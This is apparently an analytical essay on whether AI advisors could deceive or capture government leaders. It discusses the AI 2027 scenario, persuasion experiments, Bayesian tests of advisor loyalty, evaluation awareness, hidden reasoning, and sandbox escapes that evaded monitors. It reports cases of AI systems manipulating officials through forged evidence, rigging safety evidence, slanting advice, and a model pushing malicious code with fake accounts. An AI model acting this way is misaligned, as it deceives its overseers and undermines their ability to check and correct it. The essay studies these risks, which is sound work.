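The minister's story depends on her AI keeping quiet. A more candid advisor might have told her in the second year that she was losing the ability to check its work, and that its targets left out people in villages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises this objection about much more powerful people. Its author accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence, but can't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of AI companies would lose theirs if AI were aligned. They would want truthful AI advisors and could get them, and those advisors would warn them. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to compete less, and since they would deal with each other repeatedly, anyone who broke the agreement could expect retaliation.

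The author thinks everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. The notes also question whether leaders should resist handing decisions to a well-aligned AI that is wiser than they are, comparing such leaders to a ten-year-old, whom nobody would let make big decisions.

Kulveit replied by asking whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would fight that. If it served the state as an institution, nobody in particular would control it, and the humans in office would just approve what it recommended. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Medieval kings had a great deal of say in what its predecessors collected, and could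 spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent.

This shows that formal power can outlast real power, but kings are a poor example of leaders losing power without noticing. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed after defying Parliament and that James II was deposed. Later British kings, knowing what had happened to Charles and James, gave up most of their remaining power peacefully. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in a few countries, after which the others surrendered.

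In the notes, Kulveit is also asked why presidents wouldn't notice that the government's AI was bypassing them to serve the state, and change its goals. One might also expect an AI that served the state to pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. A president who understood the system could presumably intervene, but the finance minister couldn't, because by the time she disliked a recommendation she had nobody left who could rewrite the targets.

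In the notes, the author tries to make the opposing case and finds it more convincing than expected. AI companies might stop offering truthful advisors because customers prefer flattery, and governments might want AIs that justify what they are already doing. Leaders would then get no warning, even though nobody had set out to deceive them. The author still doesn't think this is very likely. AIs have to be truthful wherever people can check them, which might make them truthful elsewhere, and employees of the AI companies would want honest advice for themselves.

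A leader could also get an AI loyal to her alone. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, one of the paper's co-authors considers giving every citizen a personal AI, and concludes that it would help but wouldn't be enough. Today, a citizen suing a large company can sometimes outsmart its lawyers, because both sides think with human brains. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to the best one the company could buy. The company's AIs could also work closely together, while citizens' AIs would serve people who wanted different things. The co-author calls this a bet, and says a lack of funding has nearly halted experiments on how AIs of unequal strength bargain. The problem seems less serious for a president, who could afford an excellent AI. But if it advised her to overrule the government's system, she would have to choose between two recommendations she couldn't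 assess.

### How this differs from *AI 2027*

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI intend to take power? | Yes, and it hides this | No; AIs pursue the targets people give them |
| How long does it take? | Under three years from the committee's vote to extinction | No fixed dates; probably years or decades |
| What does trust rest on? | Good results, and safety evidence that the AI has rigged | Good results, and the success of others who use AI |
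| Would aligned AI prevent it? | It would prevent the AI takeover, but a small group could still keep power | Disputed: Kulveit thinks it wouldn't be enough, while his critic thinks it would at least protect leaders |

The good results are real in both cases, but in *AI 2027* an investigator with a better tool for reading Agent-5's thoughts could in principle prove that it was lying. The finance minister's AI isn't lying, so an investigator would have to show that its targets were wrong. That is partly a political question, since some people would rather have the power lines than the buses.

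The slower pace should help. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until the problem starts to appear, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. Progress might also stall for a while, although *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios tend to assume it won't. But extra time is useful only if governments keep people who can recognize the problem. The finance minister lost those people over about four years, each of which seemed successful at the time.

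The two kinds of scenario could also happen together. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. He thinks the most likely course is that people go partway towards gradual disempowerment, then either fail to align a more powerful AI or face some much faster takeover. If the finance minister replaced her AI with a misaligned one, it could start slanting its forecasts on the first day, and nobody in the ministry could tell.

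## Does capture require superhuman persuasion?

A misaligned AI that took over a finance minister's forecasting could change her budget without arguing with her. Discussions of AI manipulation often assume superpersuasion instead, an ability to change minds well beyond that of the most persuasive humans. If capture required superpersuasion, governments could reasonably worry less about AI advisors until they saw signs of it.

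Kokotajlo and colleagues don't assume that AI will have superhuman powers of persuasion. They expect readers to scoff at the idea that someone could read some text on a screen and then betray his country, and they reply, "Well, maybe!" But they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, so they leave it out of their story. In a footnote, they mention the AI Box experiment, a game in which one player pretends to be an AI locked in a computer and tries to talk the other into letting it out. The second player only has to keep refusing to win, yet some have lost. A few games between volunteers are weak evidence of how ministers would behave, but they suggest that people can overestimate their ability to resist persuasion.

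Kokotajlo and colleagues' further claim, that a corporate lobbyist's political skills would be enough for Agent-5, is worth checking against the plot.

### What Agent-5 needs at each step

| Step in the race ending | What wins people over | Persuasion by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The committee keeps Agent-4 | Fear of China, and arguments from OpenBrain's staff | None |
| The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy | Impressive prototypes and rigged safety evidence | Some |
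| The President rejects a treaty | A remark by OpenBrain's leaders | None shown |
| Officials use Agent-5 for hours a day | Excellent work and good company | Little |
| Politicians accept its deals | Its knowledge of what each side wants | About as much as a lobbyist's |
| Critics soften after long conversations | Charm and apparent wisdom | A lot, but the plot would work without it |
| Generals take humans out of the loop | Alarming reports about China, and success in every wargame | A good deal |

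The generals are the hardest to win over, because they are uncomfortable with what Agent-5 wants them to do. Even to persuade them, Agent-5 may not have to invent much. Its warnings about Chinese weapons are at least partly true, because by 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before being seen. An arms company's lobbyist could make much the same case, but couldn't also win every wargame, as Agent-5 does.

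The claim about the lobbyist therefore holds up fairly well for charm and argument, but less well for access. Unlike any lobbyist, Agent-5 reads the committee's private messages, builds the tool that tests its own honesty, and has 400,000 copies that share a memory. It must also judge exactly what would alarm the committee and hide it for months, while officials talk to it every day. Ordinary lobbyists misjudge people and sometimes get caught. The race ending seems to require more social skill for avoiding suspicion than for winning arguments, and the comparison with a lobbyist understates this.

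The story about OpenBrain's chief executive depends much more on persuasion, because his AI has to make him popular with millions of people. Commenting on such campaigns, Kastner imagines Agent-5 nudging people all over the internet, tailoring each nudge to what it has learned about that person's emotional triggers.

### The politician and her trusted aide

Cody Rushing argues in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) that an AI could also get a leader to believe something false without being especially eloquent. Rushing has run several of the *AI 2027* tabletop exercises, in which players must decide how persuasive AIs are that already outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. He thinks most players guess too low. He argues that people tend to picture a salesman when they should picture an advisor they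 would nearly always benefit from believing.

In his example, an AI wants a busy politician to distrust her longtime advisor. It tells her, in its usual helpful tone, that he is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, other evidence seems to confirm this. Her chief of staff mentions that the advisor has hardly been at work and leaves a lot to his own AI. An AI-fabricated think-tank report contains graphs showing that his foreign-policy advice was consistently bad. Emails flood in demanding action on the issue he told her to ignore, some of them from constituents who don't exist. When she asks the AI for evidence against its claim, it shows her the weakest counterarguments available. She also remembers dismissing its concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

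None of these messages is brilliant. The politician believes the claim because she thinks she has heard it from several independent sources, when most of them lead back to the same AI. But the plan involves a lot of forgery, and a journalist or the advisor himself might expose the report. Rushing suggests in a footnote that persuasion often needs no lies, because an AI can highlight some true evidence and ignore the rest. That would be safer for the AI, but a loyal and competent advisor would be harder to ruin using only true facts.

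Rushing lists eight things that shape what people believe:

- how useful and trustworthy the source has been before
- what the people around them believe
- what authorities believe
- how often they hear the claim
- whether believing it would make them richer or more powerful
- whether it fits their identity and existing beliefs
- the evidence
- how hard they try to find out the truth

He thinks a powerful AI would have an advantage in all of these except the last, and he expects most officials not to make that effort. Several of them would normally be separate checks on one another. If the politician's colleagues and the experts she respects all consult the same AI, their agreement is almost no evidence that they are right, though it will still seem to her that they reached it independently.

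He thinks such an AI could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", such as the aide's disloyalty, but he doesn't claim it could persuade them that one plus one is three. He also assumes, for most of the argument, that developers struggle to control their AIs' goals and that different AIs will collude.

### Three objections and some remedies

Governments already use AI, which *Rushing* offers as a reply to the objection that they might adopt it too slowly for any of this to happen. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and many legislative staffers use AI to summarize bills and prepare for debates. These examples are good evidence that AIs will have access to officials, but weaker evidence that officials will defer to them, since a staffer who lets an AI summarize a bill may still make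 up his own mind about it.

People are also stubborn, especially about things they have reasons not to believe. Rushing answers that people have an incentive to believe almost anything a very useful advisor says. The AI can also present most requests as good for a politician's constituents and her re-election, so the requests needn't threaten her identity. That seems right for where to build a data centre, which few people feel strongly about. It is much less convincing for abortion or taxes, where a politician who changed her mind would lose her supporters.

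The last objection is that somebody will expose the lie. Rushing answers that an AI which decides what a leader reads could leave out the correction or summarize it unfairly. An official who lost his job because of the lie might insist on telling the leader the truth in person, but she would have heard one argument from him and dozens from everyone else. Rushing also points out that people often keep false beliefs after others try to correct them, citing tobacco executives who maintained that smoking was safe. This is a poor example, because the companies' internal documents later showed that many executives knew about the danger.

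A rival AI might be better placed than a sacked official to expose the lie. But its goals would have to favour doing so, and someone would have to have set it up to check the first AI's work. Even then, the politician might distrust both AIs, choose a favourite, or dismiss the whole thing as a typical AI mistake. The White House faces much the same problem with Agent-4 and Elara-3.

Rushing still recommends having AIs with conflicting goals check one another. He would also keep government AIs from sharing large memories, so that copies of one system can't easily coordinate their stories. He wants outside researchers to test whether models tell the truth and publicize it widely when they don't. If an official notices a lie, the AI company could retrain the model to stop telling it, which may be easier than changing the minds of everyone who believed it. He also suggests rewarding AIs that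 report their own lies and helping politicians recognize AI-written text.

Retraining a model after somebody notices a lie could teach it to be more careful, as happens with Agent-4. Keeping memories separate looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a lie. It wouldn't stop Agent-5, whose copies secretly pass information between secure computers, but it could hamper a weaker system. Rushing doesn't think any of his remedies clearly solves the problem.

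### Would an AI be worse than a biased human expert?

A commenter on Rushing's post, who thinks mostly about controlling AIs somewhat weaker than Agent-5, objected that human technical advisors are often misaligned too. They exaggerate threats from their own field or let their politics affect their advice. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, and democracies survive. The commenter expected biased AIs to cause about the same amount of trouble, unless leaders could no longer understand the issues even with help from advisors who disagreed, and so had to defer to the AIs on a massive scale.

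In the late 1950s, for example, US Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The Air Force would receive many of the new weapons built in response. The Army and Navy expected far fewer Soviet missiles, and in 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Air Force had been badly wrong. The bias did real damage, because the Air Force's estimates had influenced a presidential election and a large military build-up. But other services had competing interests, and the government eventually got better evidence.

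Rushing replied that an AI would be not only a technical advisor but also a trusted counsellor and executive assistant, and that much of what a leader reads would reach her through its summaries of documents and conversations. Rushing thought misaligned human advisors have done limited harm because they find it hard to influence many decision-makers at once and because leaders still mostly decide for themselves whom to believe. Had the Air Force, the Army and the Navy all relied on one AI in 1958, they might have sent the President the same wrong number, and the same AI might also have interpreted the satellite photographs.

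The critic also asked what an AI could persuade people of, with catastrophic results, that a human advisor couldn't. Rushing had no particular guess, but he suggested that many small decisions might together be catastrophic, and that getting a leader to distrust one particular advisor could matter a lot. This answer is fairly weak, since human courtiers have turned rulers against their rivals for thousands of years. His case depends more on how many leaders an AI could advise at once than on any single thing it could persuade them to do.

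The critic also argued that AI companies wouldn't let their models say whatever they wanted about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. *AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt that such control would help. When OpenBrain's staff ask Agent-3 about the AI race, it acknowledges some serious theoretical concerns but adds that current methods seem to be working well so far. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this answer as repeating the company's own line. A developer that is wrong about the danger can train its AI to make the same mistake, and then be reassured when the AI agrees.

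By the end, the two writers agreed more than at the start. The critic accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs in the range of Agent-4 and Agent-5 on every question of strategy, but thought it odd to call this persuasion, because the temptation would come from the AIs' competence. Rushing had already said he wasn't sure the AI's persuasive ability needed to be very good.

The critic's description fits the race ending better, and whether people call the problem persuasion or deference affects what they would do about it. A company worried about persuasion might measure how far its model can shift opinions in a debate and restrict the model if it shifts them too far. An advisor could pass that test and still capture a minister who accepts its recommendations without debate. A government worried about deference would spend its money on people who can check the advice.

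### How persuasive is AI already?

In a comment on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a LessWrong reader guessed, wrongly in the case of written conversation, that AIs would become superhuman at mathematics long before they became superhuman at persuasion. The reader reasoned that evolution has selected for persuasiveness but hardly for mathematical ability, though they suspected that the guess might be wrong.

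*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had three weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Ordinary people shifted their partners' opinions by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, the debaters by 8.3 and the AIs by about 13.

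Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They improved slightly at most, and the AI stayed about four points ahead. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Those limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very bad at noticing a partner's false claims.

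In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These AIs are more persuasive than the best humans the researchers could recruit, but they often fail. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after their conversations, the AIs' effect on those who replied had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

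### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Agent-5 influences officials mostly by shading its advice, not by open argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to that. For the study, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. Over the next eight weeks, it secretly argued with some of them against their own views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

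The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. When the researchers treated one question as a hypothetical ballot, the covert argument changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point change could be due to chance, but the 0.05-point shift was probably real.

One reason for the weak effect is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was trying to persuade, and four in ten of those people never saw a mention. Its mentions were brief remarks in conversations about something else. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive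 messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

This result makes the chief executive's plan to win over the public through small nudges less plausible. It also counts somewhat against Rushing's view that repeated exposure would help an AI, though he had in mind much more exposure than a couple of short remarks over two months. A superintelligence with control of social media would have many more opportunities to nudge people than one chatbot, but the experiment provides no evidence that small nudges add up quickly.

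Agent-5's position is different, because government officials ask it about the decisions it wants to influence. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues resembles this more closely. In the third week, before the main experiment began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a favourable view and others a balanced one. The slanted version shifted opinion about five times as far as the eight weeks of covert argument did, and a smaller effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but it suggests that slanted answers to questions people have raised can shift opinion much more than remarks slipped into other conversations.

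Participants with the covertly persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it after the study. Such suspicion is a risk for an AI that slants its advice for years. But the researchers could detect this small difference because they had answers from about two thousand people and a comparison group with an ordinary chatbot. A defence secretary who faintly suspects that Agent-5 favours one contractor has no honest copy to compare it with, and she would lose far more by giving it up than a participant would by switching chatbots.

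### From the public to officials

Neither team studied officials receiving advice. The experts in their studies, debaters and canvassers, did the persuading. Officials might be harder to persuade than the public because they know their subjects, have staff to check claims and may lose their jobs if they get things wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AIs' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among people who knew less (7.0 points). That difference is modest, and knowing more about a policy than the average participant does not make someone comparable to an official who runs a ministry.

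In other ways officials might be easier to influence. The participants already had opinions about the policies, whereas an energy minister may have no opinion about which of two substations to upgrade first. She also expects her advisor to recommend something, and may have to decide that afternoon. An effect that fades within ten months would still be present when she decides, and the decision can last longer than the effect. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on what people gave, but Save the Children kept the first donations.

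An advisor can also change a decision without changing anybody's opinion. Suppose the energy minister asks an AI to narrow forty possible sites for a power station down to five. The AI leaves the cheapest site off the list to keep the land free for a data centre. The minister reads carefully about the five sites, argues with her staff and chooses the best one. A researcher who measured her views on energy policy before and after would find no change.

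## How much trust should a record of good advice earn?

The energy minister has no time to study the thirty-five sites the AI left off her list, and she accepts the five it recommends because its earlier advice turned out well. OpenBrain's managers come to trust Agent-3 in much the same way. They are sceptical at first about using it for company strategy, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the scepticism fades as Agent-3 builds a strong record on short-term decisions. Such decisions are also the easiest for people to check.

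An AI's record is a sensible way to judge its competence. An AI that has booked two hundred train tickets correctly will probably book the next one correctly. But the officials who rely on Agent-5 and the Chinese leaders who rely on DeepCent-2 also treat good work and the absence of disaster as signs that the AI is on their side.

### A hundred good answers

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the initial probability of a hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then divides by how likely the evidence was overall.

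Suppose a president thinks there is a 10% chance that her new advisor is disloyal. A loyal advisor would always give her good advice. A disloyal one would too, until the stakes were high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. In her first year she asks a hundred routine questions and gets a hundred good answers. Either advisor was certain to produce that record, so the calculation is:

Chance of disloyalty = (0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

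The president's estimate started at 10% and is still 10%, and another thousand good answers wouldn't change it. A president who started at 1% would also stay there, so the calculation doesn't show that the advisor is dangerous. Either president has to base her estimate on something other than the record, such as how the developer trained the advisor.

Few people would reason like this after a year of excellent advice. They would more likely treat each answer as a fresh test of reliability. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, is a formula for this kind of reasoning. It puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after s successes in n trials, so a hundred successes in a hundred trials gives 101/102, or about 99%.

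For another routine question, 99% is if anything slightly too low, since both kinds of advisor would answer it well. But Laplace's rule assumes a fixed success rate, and a disloyal advisor's rate depends on the stakes. If the next question is whether to let the advisor run the country's missile defences, the president is taking a 10% risk that she believes is 1%.

A disloyal advisor that never slips is an extreme case. Suppose instead that it slips in 1% of routine cases, giving an answer so slanted that her staff notice. It would have a 37% chance of answering a hundred questions without a slip (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times), so a hundred clean answers would lower her estimate that the advisor is disloyal from 10% to about 4%. She would need roughly 240 clean answers to lower it to 1%.

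Even that modest gain depends on how many slips her staff notice. If they notice only one in ten, a hundred apparently clean answers lower her estimate only to 9%. Loyal advisors make mistakes too, and if their honest errors were as common as the slips and looked the same, she would again learn nothing about loyalty from the record.

### How well do experts check?

Experts can miss many errors when they have reason to trust a machine. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made twelve of the next forty wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A wrong rating doesn't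 necessarily mean a missed cancer, but the ten correct suggestions did not justify accepting later ones without checking them.

People may also get worse at checking. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before that, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so other changes could explain some of the drop.

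Neither study involved an AI that was trying to hide anything. A president's economists would face a harder task than the radiologists if an AI advisor deliberately made errors that were hard to spot. They might also wait years to learn whether a forecast was wrong.

### What evidence would separate a loyal advisor from a disloyal one?

In the notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues list three possibilities that OpenBrain can't rule out when a model appears to follow the Spec. The model might be following it temporarily to achieve some other goal. It might only be trying to look as if it follows the Spec. Or it might have learned the Spec properly, but only for familiar situations, and behave differently in a sufficiently strange one. In all three cases the model would behave well in ordinary situations, so watching it in more of them wouldn't help OpenBrain tell whether it is really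 loyal.

OpenBrain therefore stages temptations, called honeypots. It tells Agent-3, for example, that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave, or that an activist has got into the building and wants to move it to an unmonitored computer. If researchers dislike Agent-3's response, they can adjust the model, erase its memory and try again the next day.

The table applies Bayes' rule to invented figures, starting each row from a 10% chance that the advisor is disloyal. It assumes each honeypot would catch a disloyal advisor 30% of the time. The last row is for a probe that reads the advisor's internal activity and sometimes gives false alarms.

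| Evidence | Likelihood if disloyal | Likelihood if loyal | Revised chance of disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good answers; a disloyal advisor never slips | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 100 good answers; a disloyal advisor slips 1% of the time | 37% | 100% | 4% |
| 10 honeypots, all resisted | 3% | 100% | 0.3% |
| One alarm from the probe | 80% | 20% | 31% |

Passing ten well-designed honeypot tests is much stronger evidence of an advisor's loyalty than giving a hundred good answers. A single alarm is inconclusive, because the advisor is still more likely to be loyal than not, but it triples the president's estimate of the chance that the advisor is disloyal. A second, independent alarm would raise that estimate to 64%. OpenBrain's executives are right to call the evidence against Agent-4 inconclusive, but they then act as if it hardly counted.

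OpenBrain also asks Agent-3 to assess the same plan twice, wiping its memory in between. OpenBrain presents the plan first as its own and then as a competitor's. This is a good test for flattery, but it wouldn't expose the energy minister's advisor, which wants a particular piece of land for a data centre whoever proposes the plan. The minister would do better to vary what the advisor stands to gain. She could give an isolated copy the same forty sites with an altered survey in which the cheapest one is useless for a data centre. If that site then appeared among the five, she would have good reason to suspect the first list. The test works only if the copy believes the survey.

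### Models that suspect a test

Real developers have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found that several of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening "faster than we anticipated", according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

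The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

This could make the president's honeypots nearly useless. If her advisor recognized 96% of them and behaved well in those, ten passes would only lower her estimate from 10% to about 9%. Real tests are probably more informative than that, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not be able to tell, or may not act any differently.

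Anthropic has looked for signs that suspecting a test affects what Mythos 5.2 does. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The omission matters because a test is still useful if a model notices it but behaves as usual.

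OpenAI also finds that its newer models often recognize tests. It therefore monitors the models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Reasoning that no longer shows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which has given developers a useful way to look for bad intentions. In *AI 2027*, Safer-1 is safe to use largely because people can read its reasoning. But models need to write out their reasoning less and less. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

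Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often models leave subjects out in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from similar measures that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

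A monitor can still watch what a model does. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without the usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

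AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But slanted advice may be easy to hide and require little reasoning. An advisor that leaves one site off a list, for example, does nothing outside its normal work.

### Looking for a planted aim

In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, then tested whether four teams could discover this hidden aim. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found it. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. A president, like the fourth team, can usually only talk to the model.

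AISI published a similar game that December, with ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. Its auditors couldn't reliably tell those models from ordinary ones. People had built the bad behaviour into the models in both games, so neither shows how easily an auditor could find an aim that arose by accident in training.

### Safety cases that an AI wrote

A safety case is supposed to give leaders better grounds for trust than a track record does. In the slowdown ending, AIs write most of Safer-4's safety case, and its conclusion turns out to be true. But a capable disloyal AI would also write a convincing case, so a convincing case is weak evidence of loyalty by itself.

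Suppose the president's advisor submits a safety case with forty claims, and her experts test the thirty they can and find them all true. A disloyal advisor would have made sure that the testable claims were true and put anything false among the other ten. The thirty true claims still limit how the advisor could be dangerous, but the experts shouldn't assume that the remaining ten are equally sound. It wouldn't matter who wrote the safety case if a computer could verify the whole argument, as it can with a mathematical proof, but nobody yet knows how to state "this advisor is loyal" in a form that a computer could prove.

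Real safety cases have some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI calls the ability to monitor its models "a core pillar" of its own safety cases. So far it has relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which it expects to become less informative.

Outside reviewers can help if they see enough of the evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. When METR reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.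 Still, reviewers who work only from a report can find a bad argument more easily than a false observation. METR expects to work under different terms in future.

### Is a patient, flawless deceiver realistic?

Real models have often misbehaved in ways that people noticed. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a model would have about a 99% chance of exposing itself within twenty runs.

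The model wasn't subtle about its reasons either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real people. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This looks more like recklessness than patient disloyalty. In another test, which an error had made impossible to solve, AISI caught a model running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

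Deliberate underperformance also seems to have been rare, at least until recently. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that, as of December 2025, AISI had found that models could underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) judged that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for current models.

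A flawless deceiver would have to do much better than any of these. It would have to behave well in every conversation, keep its copies' stories consistent, and recognize a real opportunity without ever falling for a staged one. Even Agent-4 can't do this, and OpenBrain's researchers find signs of its scheming within weeks.

But the known cases are only the ones somebody noticed. AISI describes its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound. Developers also train their models to stop misbehaving, which may only make them more careful not to get caught, as with Agent-4. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested. Either would produce good behaviour in tests,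 so more good results of the same kind won't show which is responsible.

How much the president should learn from her advisor's record depends on what share of disloyal advisors never slip. Suppose one in ten never does, and the rest slip in 1% of routine cases. If she starts with a 10% estimate that her advisor is disloyal, a hundred clean answers would lower it to just under 5%, and a thousand would lower it to about 1%. After that it would hardly move, because the only disloyal advisors likely to have such a record are the ones that never slip.

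## Would leaders who refuse AI advice really lose out?

The scenarios suggest that a president who refuses an AI advisor because she can't be sure it is loyal would lose her job before long to somebody less careful. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the officials who refuse Agent-5 lose to rivals who use it. In 80,000 Hours' version of gradual disempowerment, politicians get AI advisors because their opponents are already winning with them.

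Several pressures could produce this result. Voters and employers could remove people who abstain, or abstainers could notice that their colleagues are doing well and copy them. A government that fears a foreign rival could deploy AI everywhere before anyone has shown that its advice is good. These pressures work at very different speeds, and *AI 2027* allows only about two and a half years between officials getting Agent-5 and almost everyone dying.

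### Elections and promotions

Suppose 10% of the members of a parliament take AI advice, and at each election they keep their seats 1.1 times as often as the abstainers. Suppose also that the newcomers who fill the empty seats include the same share of users as the members who survived. The ratio of users to abstainers starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each term. Users hold half the seats once the ratio has grown ninefold, which takes:

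Number of terms = ln 9 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 23

| How often users keep their seats, compared with abstainers | Terms until users hold half the seats | Years, with two-year terms | Users' share after one election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as often | 23 | 46 | 11% |
| 1.5 times as often | Between five and six | 11 | 14% |
| 3 times as often | 2 | 4 | 25% |

Between December 2027 and the middle of 2030, the United States holds one general election for Congress and the presidency. Even if politicians who use AI advice did three times as well in that election as those who refuse it, the users would hold only a quarter of the seats afterward.

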